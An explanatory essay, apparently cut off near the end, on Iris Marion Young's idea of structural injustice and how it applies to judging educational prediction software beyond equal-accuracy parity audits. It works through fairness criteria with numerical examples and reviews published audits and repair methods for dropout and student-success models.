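# Structural injustice as a test of educational technology, beyond equal accuracy across groups

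## Educational technology, schooling and the idea of structural injustice

Structural injustice is systematic disadvantage that ordinary rules, institutions and habits produce together, whether or not anyone intends it. Some education researchers now use the idea to judge educational technology, meaning the software and devices schools use to teach, test and keep track of students. Suppose a state predicts which students will drop out of high school, its predictions are equally accurate for Black, Hispanic and white students, and most of its dropouts come from a few poor schools. The predictions can stay equally accurate while those schools keep losing students at the same rate.

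Researchers usually check such a tool for parity, meaning that some measure of its decisions, accuracy or errors is equal across groups of students. The state in the example would pass a parity check on accuracy. People who worry about structural injustice also ask why those few schools lose so many students, and whether the predictions help to change that or only help officials cope with it.

### Models, labels and thresholds

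The debate concerns four kinds of tool. Risk prediction software estimates which students will fail a course or leave school. Software that uses these estimates to alert school staff is called an early warning system, and Wisconsin has run one statewide. Automated scoring software marks essays or assigns grades. Monitoring software checks camera footage or the text of students' messages for signs of cheating, boredom or violent intent. Tutoring software chooses the next problem or hint based on how a student has done so far.

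Most of these tools contain a predictive model, a formula that a computer works out from past cases to turn facts about a student into an estimate. To build a dropout model, a developer collects earlier students' records, such as attendance, grades and suspensions, along with each student's recorded outcome, called the label. A program then searches for the formula that best reproduces the labels from the other records, and the developer applies that formula to current students, whose outcomes are not yet known.

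Accuracy means agreement with the label, so a model can be very accurate even when the label was a poor choice. A state's database may record only whether a student graduated within four years, in which case a student who finishes in five gets the same "dropped out" label as one who left at sixteen. For an essay scorer, the label is typically a mark that a human reader gave, so the software copies the readers' judgment, including any flaws in it.

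A dropout model estimates a student's chance of not graduating on time, say 35 percent, but staff can't act on the estimate until somebody sets a threshold for flagging students. In a hypothetical school with 200 ninth-graders, 40 will not graduate on time. With the threshold at 50 percent, the software might flag 30 students, including 22 of those 40. The other 8 are false alarms, students who would have graduated on time anyway, and the 18 of the 40 who weren't flagged are missed students. If the school lowers the threshold to 25 percent, the software might flag 70 students, including 34 of the 40. That would reduce the number of missed students to 6 but increase the number of false alarms to 36.

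Which threshold is better depends on what happens to a student who is flagged. If she gets a tutor, a false alarm wastes little more than the tutor's time. If she is put in a remedial track, or her teachers change what they expect of her, a false alarm does much more harm, and the harm falls on her. The model does not determine what follows a flag. A parity audit, the usual fairness check, computes measures such as the false alarm rate for each group of students and compares them.

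### Iris Marion Young on oppression without a tyrant

The concept of structural injustice has a long history, but the American political theorist Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) popularized the term in her late work of the 2000s, according to the survey article *Structural injustice*. She came to the idea through the older concept of oppression. Her book *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) distinguishes five kinds of oppression, a model reprinted in her *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014). She writes there that the word traditionally meant the tyranny of a ruling group, as in South Africa under apartheid. The social movements of the 1960s and 1970s extended it to the disadvantage that some people suffer through the everyday practices of a "well-intentioned liberal society".

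This kind of oppression comes from norms that people don't question and from what happens when everybody follows the rules. The people who keep it going are mostly just doing their jobs. Young, following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, counts education, medicine and public administration among the liberal and "humane" practices through which modern societies exercise power. She does not deny that individuals also harm others on purpose, and she holds that for every oppressed group there is another that is privileged in relation to it.

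Iris Marion Young's five faces of oppression are exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Cultural imperialism, in which one group's experience is treated as the norm and everyone else's as a departure from it, is probably the most relevant to software that grades language or monitors behavior.

### Sandy's apartment

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), a lecture Young gave at the University of Kansas, contains the example that readers now associate with her. Sandy, a white single mother of two, lives in a run-down city building that a developer has bought to turn into condominiums, though she already wanted to leave. She works as a sales clerk at a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a place closer to her job. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help her.

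Most homes near the mall are single-family houses, and the few apartments there cost too much. Most suburban apartments in Sandy's price range are on the far side of the city. She decides she needs a car and makes a down payment with money she had meant for rent. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months of searching, with the eviction date close, she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work, where the children will have the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, which is typical there. Because she has spent her savings on the car, she can't take the apartment and may soon be homeless.

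*State mediated structural injustice* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, retells the story, in which the landlords and agents all obey the law and treat Sandy decently. Young calls her situation an injustice even though nobody has wronged her, and in the lecture she gives two reasons. Sandy is not at fault, since she holds a steady job and looks after her children. Her trouble also has social causes and is not mere bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because anybody could have predicted a shortage of cheap apartments in a city with a healthy property market and little large-scale non-profit housing.

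Young later stopped relying on Sandy's blamelessness. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, she grants that Sandy's past choices helped put her in her position. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay, reports that she regards such facts as "not very relevant to the judgment of injustice". For her, the question is whether anyone should be in so vulnerable a position at all. This version of the argument is better, and it carries over to schools. A student who drops out has usually missed or failed classes, so a critic of the 2003 account could reply that the student is partly at fault and leave it there. On the 2011 account, that fault has little bearing on whether the student's position is unjust.

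The 2011 book also gives the definition that most later writers use. In the wording the review essay quotes, structural injustice exists when social processes systematically threaten large groups of people with domination, or with the loss of what they need to develop and use their abilities. The lecture adds that the same processes open up opportunities for others. The definition applies readily to education, since school is where people are supposed to develop many of their abilities.

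### What a structure is

Young argues that social structures exist only in what people do, and she draws on several social theorists for her account of them. She warns against picturing a structure as a wall that stands in someone's way.

She takes from the sociologist Peter Blau the idea that people occupy positions that stand in definite relations to one another. Sandy is a tenant, and her position differs from that of someone who owns apartment buildings or runs a zoning board, though those people face constraints too. She takes from the sociologist Anthony Giddens the idea that people reproduce structures by acting on the rules and resources they find. In her example, many Americans think of suburbs as more comfortable than city centers, so those who can afford it move there, which helps to produce better schools and shops in the suburbs. These moves also drain people and resources from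 some city neighborhoods, which then become the worse places people believed them to be.

Past decisions also have lasting physical results. Where planners put a highway or rail line decades ago still determines who can get to work. Many people's choices may also combine to produce something that none of them wanted and that later people have to treat as given.

Something like Sandy's story could easily happen in a school. Suppose some parents move to a district with better test scores, and an experienced teacher takes a job closer to home. The district assigns counselors by enrollment, using the same formula for every school, so a shrinking high school has only one left. She sees students in the order they ask, and a boy who has begun to miss class doesn't ask. Each of these people has a decent reason and breaks no rule, but the boy drops out in eleventh grade. Software that flagged him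 in ninth grade as likely to drop out would have been correct.

### How it differs from wrongdoing and from unequal shares

Structural injustice "is distinct from wrongs traceable to specific individual actions or policies", according to Young's 2011 book, as quoted in a reading guide for the University at Buffalo's *Social Philosophy* (2021) course. The two often occur together. Young blames banks for redlining, or refusing loans in certain neighborhoods, and landlords for letting their buildings decay. Many such wrongs help explain why poor people can't find housing, but she argues that affordable apartments would still be scarce without them. Similarly, a teacher who marks Black students down out of prejudice commits an individual wrong, but firing him would still leave the high school with one counselor.

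Structural injustice also differs from an unequal distribution of goods, meaning who has how much of something at a given time. In the lecture Young agrees with the philosopher John Rawls that justice concerns a society's major institutions, but in her 1990 model she argues that justice cannot be a matter of distribution alone. She also wants to include how decisions get made, how a society divides up its work, and culture. If a state gave every student an identical laptop, that would not settle who chose the software, what the software counts as good English, or what happens to a student after a bad score.

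Wolff's discussion of Young in *Structural Harm, Structural Injustice, Structural Repair* begins from the philosopher Annette Baier's remark that morality is an art of "selecting which harms to notice and worry about". Choosing a fairness measure also partly determines which harms people notice. Comparing error rates by race shows whether errors fall unevenly by race, but it does not reveal a shortage of counselors.

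### Who is responsible when nobody is to blame

Young thinks that others may have to do something for Sandy even if nobody wronged her. In her view, the opposite conclusion comes from relying on a single idea of responsibility, which she calls the liability model. Under this model, people look for the person or organization whose voluntary act caused the harm, then blame them, punish them or make them pay. Finding the culprit normally clears everybody else. The model also assumes that background conditions were acceptable until someone departed from them, but in Sandy's case those conditions are the problem.

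Young keeps the liability model for crimes and other traceable wrongs and adds a second one, which she first calls political responsibility and later the social connection model. Under this model, people whose actions contribute to a process with unjust results share a responsibility to change it, even though they are not to blame for it. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and the past matters only for understanding how the process came about. People have much discretion over what to do, but nobody can meet the responsibility alone, because it requires joining with others to change how things work, often through government. Victims share it too, and Young argues that on many issues they should take the lead, since they have the most at stake and understand things that people in stronger positions may miss.

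One objection is that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young responds with four considerations that help people judge how much responsibility they have: their connection to the process, their power over it, the privilege they draw from it, and their interest in changing it. For a dropout predictor, these would apply to different people. A state education department has the most power over school budgets, and a software company profits from the contract. Families at the few schools with most of the dropouts have the strongest interest in change but usually little power.

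The review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* makes a strong case that Young gave up on liability too soon. Blaming one party does not clear the others. If a factory owner keeps a dangerous workplace, the companies that press her for ever-lower costs are liable too. Young sometimes assumes that people are liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been milder, without them, but the law widely rejects this condition. If two people light separate fires, either of which would have burned down a house, both are liable for the house. The essay also criticizes Young for never explaining what "contributing" to an injustice means. It questions her claim that blame makes people defensive and discourages collective action, since blaming Nike for conditions in its suppliers' factories seems to have helped mobilize ordinary shoppers.

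This criticism matters for educational technology, which often involves only a few parties, such as the company that sells a tool and the district that buys it. If the district keeps using the tool after its own staff have reported that it harms students, ordinary blame is enough, and talk of shared responsibility could even help the district avoid it. Young's model better fits the other half of the opening example, the concentration of the state's poor students in a few schools, which no single contract or official caused.

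Writers on education took an early interest in Young. *Education and the politics of difference* (2006), published in *Educational Philosophy and Theory*, examines her work in relation to schools and links her criticism of supposedly neutral policies to schools' attachment to merit and standardized tests. But her influence was limited, and almost twenty years later Nikolaidis (2025), in *Structural educational injustice, political responsibility, and epistemic activism*, still found that philosophers of education mostly trace injustice to individuals.

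### How the idea reached educational AI

The software version of the idea came out of the pandemic, when school closures affected nearly 1.25 billion students and administrators bought technology in a hurry. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) sets out what this approach would mean for educational AI. It appeared in the same edited book as Kizilcec and Lee's chapter on algorithmic fairness in education, which explains how to measure whether a tool serves different groups equally well. *Beyond "Fairness"* criticizes that chapter by name.

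Despite the shared term, Madaio and colleagues cite Young only once, for the point that including more kinds of people does not by itself undo oppression. They rely mainly on Black feminist scholars and on critical theory, a tradition of social theory that examines how power shapes institutions and ideas, with the aim of changing them. From the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw they take intersectionality, her term for the way kinds of discrimination overlap. Crenshaw showed that laws that treated race and sex separately failed Black women, who faced discrimination on both grounds at once. From the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins they take the "matrix of domination", a model of how a society distributes power, penalties and benefits. Like Young, Madaio and colleagues hold that oppression works through ordinary routines and doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Young's writings remain the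 clearest source on what "structural" means and who has to act.

Madaio and colleagues' central claim is that an educational tool can perform equally well for every group of students and still reproduce the inequalities of the school system it serves. They accept that comparing a tool's performance across groups may be a good start, but object to treating it as the whole of fairness. They also object to the assumption, which they quote from Kizilcec and Lee, that "the innovation is beneficial in general" and that the only remaining job is to distribute the benefits fairly. They want researchers to also ask what a tool is for, whose idea of a good student it reflects, and whether it should exist.

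### Unequal schools in the United States

Madaio and colleagues say they focus on the United States because of their experience living there. They believe that similar forces shape societies everywhere, though in different ways, and one of their examples is British. But much of their case rests on the history of American schools, so readers elsewhere would have to find the local equivalent.

On one account, American governments have for decades tied much school funding to standardized test results, a policy with roots in *A Nation at Risk*, a federal report of 1983. The reasoning was that schools must measure the gaps between students before anyone can pay to close them. But test results also vary with parents' wealth and their ability to buy test preparation. In the 2010s, a federal grant program called Race to the Top encouraged schools to test more often and to buy technology for testing.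 Schools with poor broadband and aging computers, which tended to serve students already at a disadvantage, had the most trouble using it.

Schools remain largely separated by race more than sixty years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). The paper cites a 2020 analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, which found that 69 percent of Black students attended a school where most students were Black, Hispanic, Asian or American Indian, compared with 13 percent of white students. Black children were also more than twice as likely as white children to attend a high-poverty school.

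In the 2017–18 school year, the latest for which Madaio and colleagues had official data, national graduation rates were 89.1 percent for white students, 81 percent for Hispanic students, 79 percent for Black students and 67.1 percent for students with disabilities. These pre-pandemic averages do not by themselves prove structural injustice in Young's sense, because they do not show the processes that produced the gaps. The school funding, segregation and testing policies described above may be among those processes, but evidence is needed to determine how much each contributed.

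In the same figures, the base rate for not graduating (the share of a group with that outcome) was 21 percent among Black students and about 11 percent among white students. A developer who trains a dropout predictor on such records therefore starts from a difference of nearly two to one.

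## How a parity audit works and what it can show

To audit a dropout predictor for parity, an analyst needs to know each past student's group, whether the software flagged her, and whether she graduated. Counting the combinations gives a flagging rate and error rates for each group. The counting is quick, but the results are harder to interpret, because groups with different graduation rates will almost always differ on some measure, even if the software treats every record the same way.

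### Where bias enters

Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, divide the development and use of a predictive tool into three stages. In the measurement stage, developers choose and collect data. In the model learning stage, a program works out a formula from the data. In the action stage, software or staff use the resulting predictions. Their running example is a program that helps a college choose applicants by predicting who will succeed there.

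Some of the greatest difficulties come from how success is measured. Suppose the college defines success as a high grade average. Biased graders, poor access to study resources and anxiety about confirming a stereotype about their group can lower disadvantaged students' grades, and the model will treat those lower grades as less success. A parity audit won't catch this, because a model that correctly predicts an unfairly low grade has made no error.

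The facts that developers use to make predictions can also favor some students. Grades in Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level classes taught in high school, give a model little information about applicants whose schools don't offer them, and those schools are more common in low-income districts. Accuracy can also depend on whose records developers collect. Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2014), whom Kizilcec and Lee cite, tested software that detects emotions such as boredom and confusion. It was more accurate for rural, suburban and urban students when it was trained on data from the same kind of place. Gardner and colleagues (2019) found that dropout models trained mostly on men's records were less accurate for women.

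A model reproduces the patterns in its training data. A language model trained on Google News articles learned that "male" is to "computer programmer" as "female" is to "homemaker". Developers can overlook such problems if they look only at overall accuracy, since a model can do badly on a small group without lowering the average much. Switching to another kind of model does not reliably fix this. In the comparisons that Kizilcec and Lee review, no type of model was fairer in general, and results changed even when researchers split the same data differently into training and test sets.

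A sound prediction can still lead to unfair action. An admissions officer who distrusts the software may question its predictions only when they contradict her stereotypes. Staff may also mistake a correlation for a cause. SAT scores predict college grades, but a student who raises her score with a preparation course may not earn the grades her new score predicts. Many predictions are also weak. In one competition, hundreds of researchers used years of detailed survey data to predict how children's lives would turn out, and the best model explained only about 20 percent of the variation in high school grades.

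Most fairness measures apply to model learning, where a developer already has a table of right and wrong predictions. A parity audit covers this stage best because it is the easiest to measure. Judging the other stages requires knowing, for example, which students the data should represent or whether being flagged discourages a student.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Kizilcec and Lee trace most group measures to three criteria. In the formulas below, D = 1 means the tool flags a student, Y = 1 means the student will not graduate, and G is the student's group, A or B. Pr stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given".

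Independence requires equal flagging rates:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B)

Equal flagging across groups suits people who want a tool to push toward equal outcomes, or who think that the flag itself does harm. But it ignores what happens to students. If women drop out of a course more often in the first week because they sign up for more courses to find the best fit, equal flagging would hide that.

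Separation requires equal error rates, which takes two equations:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The upper equation requires the tool to find the same share of at-risk students in each group. The lower one equalizes the false-alarm rate, the share of future graduates who get a flag. To achieve separation, a developer usually has to set a different threshold for each group, so two students with the same score may get different treatment.

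Sufficiency requires a flag to mean the same thing in every group:

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The quantity on each side is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that turn out to be right. Kizilcec and Lee show that equal PPV guarantees little by itself. Suppose that 25 percent of men and 50 percent of women will drop out. A tool that flags every man is right 25 percent of the time. If it flags only a handful of women and is also right about 25 percent of them, it satisfies sufficiency. A college that tutored flagged students would then tutor all the men and almost none of the women who needed it.

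Another approach, individual fairness, requires a tool to treat similar students similarly. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012. Experts must first agree on what makes two students similar, such as how well prepared they are for a course, and that judgment can itself be unfair. Deleting race or gender from the data does not achieve much, because a model can often infer them from the remaining data.

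### A worked example

Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 students each, and that 400 students in A and 100 in B will not graduate. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the students who will not graduate, and 60 percent of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who will not graduate | 400 | 100 |
| Students who will graduate | 600 | 900 |
| Flagged students | 400 | 100 |
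| Correct flags | 240 | 60 |
| Missed students | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 160 | 40 |
| False-alarm rate | 26.7% | 4.4% |

Among students who will graduate, those in A are six times as likely as those in B to get a false alarm. The tool satisfies sufficiency as defined above, but only half of separation. It also fails independence, since it flags 40 percent of A and 10 percent of B.

This is a matter of arithmetic. Call the base rate p, and call the share of at-risk students that the tool finds the true positive rate, or TPR. In a group of N students, pN are at risk and the tool finds TPR × pN of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so the number of flags is TPR × pN / PPV. The remaining flags, a share 1 − PPV of the total, are false alarms:

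false alarms = TPR × pN × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing by the number of future graduates, (1 − p)N, gives the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For A this is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 26.7 percent. For B it is 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 4.4 percent. Only the base rate differs between the two calculations.

A developer would have to give something up to equalize the false-alarm rates. Lowering the rate in A to 4.4 percent while still finding 60 percent of the at-risk students there would require 90 percent of the flags in A to be right, which would take much better predictions. If that share stayed at 60 percent, the tool could find only 40 of the 400 at-risk students in A. The developer could instead raise the rate in B to 26.7 percent by adding 200 false alarms there, but then only one flag in five would be right. The conflict disappears only when the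 groups have the same base rate or the tool makes no mistakes.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published this identity to settle a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had shown that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct, but no adjustment could have satisfied both sides, because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data reoffended.

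The same thing would happen with the American graduation figures for 2017–18. If a dropout predictor caught the same share of Black students as of white students who weren't going to graduate, and its flags were right equally often for both groups, it would wrongly flag Black students who were going to graduate at about 2.2 times the rate of their white counterparts.

A gap in false-alarm rates therefore does not prove that a tool is badly made, but it still burdens the 160 students in group A. The choice of measure, like the choice of threshold, should depend on what happens to flagged students. The false-alarm rate probably matters most if they go on academic probation, and the share of missed students probably matters most if they get a personal tutor. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical idea that no statistic can settle. Structural critics of parity start from the fact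 that the identity takes the base rate as given. It would hold even if every dropout in group A came from three badly funded schools.

### The same argument fifty years ago

Education researchers had this argument long before schools used machine learning. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in colleges that took federal money, and people began to ask whether admissions tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate that followed.

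T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service published the first formal definition of test bias in 1968. She called a test biased against a group if "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup", for example if Black students regularly earned better college grades than their scores predicted. This definition is close to sufficiency. Cleary then compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence of bias. She identified Black students from an admissions office's records, an NAACP list, and class photographs. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, though Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the grades themselves may have been biased.

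Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depended on how a college used a test, not just on the scores. He wanted each group's share of the places to match its share of the people who would succeed. In the example above, the ratio of flagged students to students who will not graduate should be the same in both groups. The tool would pass, since it flags 400 students in A and 100 in B.

In 1971, 46 years before Chouldechova's paper, Richard Darlington put several definitions of test fairness into a common form and proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's conflicted unless the test was perfect or the groups did not differ in the outcome. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that, in each group, a test should select the same share of the people who would succeed, which is one half of separation, and Robert Linn described equal PPV without recommending it. A 1976 special issue of a measurement journal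 covered most of the criteria that computer scientists use today.

The work then largely stopped, with researchers holding several definitions and no agreed way to choose between them. Some thought the definitions distracted from the real problem, which was what to do for disadvantaged students. Cole wrote in 2001 that decades of research had not supplied "any analyses to unequivocally indicate fairness or unfairness". Outside the testing profession, the Association of Black Psychologists had called in 1969 for a moratorium on standardized tests, which it said people used to deny economic opportunities. Hutchinson and Mitchell want computer scientists to avoid the same impasse by stating which values each criterion serves.

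### What audits have found

Still, parity audits have advantages, most obviously that other people can check them. Two analysts using the same records and definitions should get the same numbers, but they may disagree about whether a tool reproduces oppression. Audits also fit discrimination law. As Kizilcec and Lee explain, American law distinguishes deliberate unequal treatment from "disparate impact", a disproportionate effect on a protected group that a complainant can challenge without proving intent. A table of rates by race is the natural evidence for such an effect.

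Audits also find real defects, some of which would otherwise go unnoticed. In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (2023; journal version 2025), Bird, Castleman and Song examined two models they built from the records of Virginia's community colleges. One predicts whether a student will pass a course with at least a C, and the other whether the student will earn a degree or certificate. Among students with low predicted success, Black students did worse than white students with the same score. A college that offered extra advising to the lowest scorers would therefore help some white students ahead of Black students who were at greater risk.

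Earlier audits at other colleges compared error rates and mostly found the opposite, that algorithms are too pessimistic about Black students. Bird and colleagues report that they would have concluded the same about their own models if they had used that measure. The conflict in the worked example therefore also occurs in real student records.

The details of the Virginia audit show why audits are worth doing. In the degree model, the bias was nearly four times as large when the college defined "at risk" as the bottom tenth of scores as when it used the bottom half. Adding race reduced the bias in the course model but not in the degree model, although the same team built both from the same source. Bias was more than twice as large among new students, about whom the colleges had few records, as among returning ones. Collecting better information about new students might therefore help, a practical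 suggestion that a general critique of prediction would not have produced.

The harm from an error also depends on how the prediction is used. Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, found that prediction models can wrongly forecast failure for Black and Hispanic students who go on to graduate. An admissions office could reject a student because of such a forecast. If the college used the same forecast to assign support, she might get more help, according to *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, a news release from the American Educational Research Association.

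Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, audited four knowledge tracing models, which predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Tutoring programs use these predictions to decide what the student should practice. The researchers trained the models on 15.9 million mathematics answers from about 119,000 pupils on the learning platform Eedi. All four were less accurate for pupils who qualified for free school meals or similar support, a common British indicator of poverty. The gap was about two points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

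The most accurate model had the largest gap. Unlike the others, it learned how hard each question is, and when Dang and colleagues removed that component, both the extra accuracy and the extra gap disappeared. They also tried two standard repairs: giving more weight in training to underrepresented combinations of group and answer, and penalizing the model for carrying information about a student's group. Neither changed the gap noticeably, except in one run on other data, where the model's overall accuracy collapsed.

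Dang and colleagues also show how much an audit can depend on a choice that looks minor. In data from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, they had to decide what score counted as a correct answer. The models' performance differed significantly between men and women with a cut-off of 40 or 70, but not with 60. The gap between poorer and richer areas appeared at 40 but not at 70. An auditor who reported only one cut-off could have reached any of several conclusions, so readers can check an audit only if the auditor publishes such choices. On Eedi, 71 percent of the pupils had no record of whether they were poor, so no audit could include them in a comparison by poverty. Even when an audit finds a gap, a difference of two points may or may not matter to a pupil, and Dang and colleagues say they cannot claim harm without studying the decisions that follow.

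Kizilcec and Lee anticipate the complaint that this approach is too narrow. They acknowledge "the importance of addressing systemic patterns of injustice" behind unfair algorithms and the danger of treating the status quo as fixed, but reply in a single sentence that computational research can still help to bring about social change. Their point is reasonable, because a district that has to publish the number of students it missed, by race, gives parents evidence for a complaint, and such figures have often led to reforms.

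Madaio and colleagues are slightly unfair to Kizilcec and Lee in objecting to their assumption of general benefit. Kizilcec and Lee use that assumption to introduce a diagram of three hypothetical cases, in which a technology helps everybody but narrows, preserves or widens an existing gap. They then say that most studies of educational technology have found widening gaps. But their chapter never discusses how a school would decide that a tool should not exist, so the broader criticism stands.

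### Repairing a vendor's early warning system

A school that finds a disparity usually wants to fix it, but often it can't change the model. Colleges buy early warning systems from companies whose contracts keep the formula, the training data and the choice of label out of reach, so the college gets only a score for each student. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested what a college in this position can achieve by adjusting those scores.

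A public college in Ontario, Canada, gave the researchers 15 years of records covering 168,550 students entering their first semester, 97,599 of them domestic and 70,951 international. The researchers couldn't experiment on the college's own system, so they built a replica using the same broad type of model and 46 facts available at enrollment, including age, gender, school grades and part of the postal code. They trained it on half of the records, used a quarter to tune the scores and the repairs, and kept 42,138 records for the final test. From then on they treated the replica as a vendor's product whose formula they couldn't see. The label was whether a student completed the program in the allowed time.

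The researchers call a prediction of success "positive", so their false positives are missed students and their false negatives are false alarms. The figures here use this reference's terms. Before any repair, the system flagged 24.4 percent of domestic and 8.4 percent of international students, and it missed about half of all the students who would not succeed. The published rates imply that about 34 percent of domestic students and 16 percent of international students did not succeed. Because these base rates differ, the fairness criteria were bound to conflict. The table shows the error rates after the researchers applied each repair to residency.

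| Repair | Domestic: false alarms | Domestic: missed | International: false alarms | International: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 43.8% | 1.9% | 56.3% |
| GetFair | 5.2% | 49.9% | 1.9% | 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 7.9% | 43.8% | 1.9% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 11.7% | 38.4% | 1.7% | 58.2% |
| Bias scores | 7.9% | 43.8% | 2.2% | 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation | 7.9% | 43.8% | 1.0% | 77.3% |
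| Group-balanced thresholds | 37.1% | 16.4% | 50.0% | 8.7% |

GetFair looks for a single threshold that balances equal flagging rates against accuracy. It brought the two flagging rates closer by flagging fewer domestic students. As a result, half of the domestic students in trouble went unnoticed, up from 44 percent. This would look like progress on a dashboard that shows only flagging rates.

The decoupled classifiers, which fit a separate correction for each group, changed only 23 of 42,138 predictions when the researchers applied them to age, and none when they applied them to gender or residency.

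Reject option applies to students whose predicted chance of success is close to even. It predicts success for those in the group it treats as disadvantaged and flags the others. The researchers had set it to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged. That group was international students, whom the system was already flagging much less often than domestic students, so the gap in flagging rates widened. The system gave more domestic students false alarms but missed fewer who were at risk. It also missed slightly more at-risk international students.

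Bias mitigation uses a stand-in model to estimate how a student's prediction would change if she belonged to another group. It too favored the smallest group, changing 706 predictions, all for international students and all from "at risk" to "will succeed". The published rates imply that roughly 580 of these students were going to fail or leave. The method made the same mistake in each of 20 repeated runs with different random starting points.

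The bias-score method flips predictions until the groups' error rates differ by no more than a set amount. Its worst result was for gender. Without a repair, 6.9 percent of successful men got false alarms, compared with 3.4 percent of successful women. The method closed this gap by flagging hardly any students, which cut both rates to below 1 percent. But the share of struggling women whom the system missed rose from 56 to 84 percent, and the share of struggling men from 41 to 73 percent. By the published rates, about 3,400 more struggling students were left off the advisors' lists, while about 1,500 successful students avoided a false alarm.

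Group-balanced thresholds instead flagged about half of every group. They missed few struggling students but wrongly flagged half of the successful international students. McConvey and colleagues consider this useless for setting priorities, since a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students would have about 100 flagged students per advisor in the first weeks of term. But a college with enough advisors to contact half of its new students would reach far more of those in trouble this way than with any other method in the table.

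The college grouped non-binary students, those who declined to answer and those with missing data as "unknown" gender, and only 42 of them were in the test set. Before any repair, the system gave false alarms to 6 of the 18 successful students in this group. With so few students, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 57 percent. No repair method improved the results without flagging either almost no students or half of all students. Parity audits are least reliable for the smallest groups, which may include the students who most need them.

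The researchers use "fairness theatre" for repairs that make the measures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. They do not suggest that colleges intend to deceive anyone. They also do not apply the term to methods like the decoupled classifiers, which fail by changing nothing.

The results depend partly on the researchers' decision to use group size to determine who was disadvantaged, and an informed college might have chosen differently. Rerunning reject option to favor the group with the lowest predicted success narrowed the gap in flagging rates from 16.1 to 8.6 points. The system then missed fewer struggling international students and more struggling domestic ones. With the same change, bias mitigation altered no predictions. The replica may also behave differently from the vendor's software. The data come from one college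 and contain no usable information on race or disability, and nobody observed what advisors did with the flags.

A fairly strong result still holds despite these limits. A repair that works only on scores adds little or no new information about any student, so it mostly determines who bears the errors the model already makes. To reduce those errors, the college would need better data or a say in how the vendor builds the model. It would also need control over the label, which here counts a student who transfers to another institution as unsuccessful, just like one who fails every course.

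## How a structural assessment works, step by step

Suppose a company perfected its dropout predictor. In the worked example, with 1,000 students in each group, it would flag the 400 students in group A and the 100 in group B who will not graduate, and no one else. It would therefore satisfy separation and sufficiency. A parity audit could fault it only for failing independence, which requires equal flagging rates, because it would flag four times as many students in A as in B.

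Requiring equal flagging would make the tool worse. With 250 flags in each group, it would miss at least 150 at-risk students in A and give at least 150 false alarms in B. No other equal number would lower this minimum of 300 errors. For any number k from 100 to 400, the tool misses at least 400 − k students in A and wrongly flags at least k − 100 in B, a total of at least 300 errors. Numbers outside that range produce even more.

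Neither version of the tool takes into account why group A loses so many students. Two districts with the same counts would also get the same parity audit result, even if one gave its flagged students tutors and the other moved them into a remedial track.

If the perfect predictor is still perfect after the school acts on its flags, then all 400 flagged students in A left anyway, and the school's action achieved nothing. A school that used the flags well would keep some of these students until graduation, and in its records they would look the same as false alarms.

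A structural assessment tests whether a tool's purpose, categories, data and use reproduce structural injustice, however accurate the tool is. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls algorithmic fairness necessary but not sufficient for just AI. The perfect predictor supports the claim that fairness is not sufficient, but it is doubtful that fairness is necessary, at least when it is defined as independence. If being flagged gets students a tutor, at-risk students in group A are better off with the perfect predictor, which fails independence, than with a tool that satisfies it by missing 150 of them.

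### Three critiques of group fairness

Computer scientists learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit misleads people who study fairness, because fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts, rather than of the software they use. Their main example is the risk score that American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. A developer may guarantee that the gap between racial groups stays below some percentage at a given threshold. But judges don't always follow the scores, and the guarantee can fail if they overrule them more often for one group.

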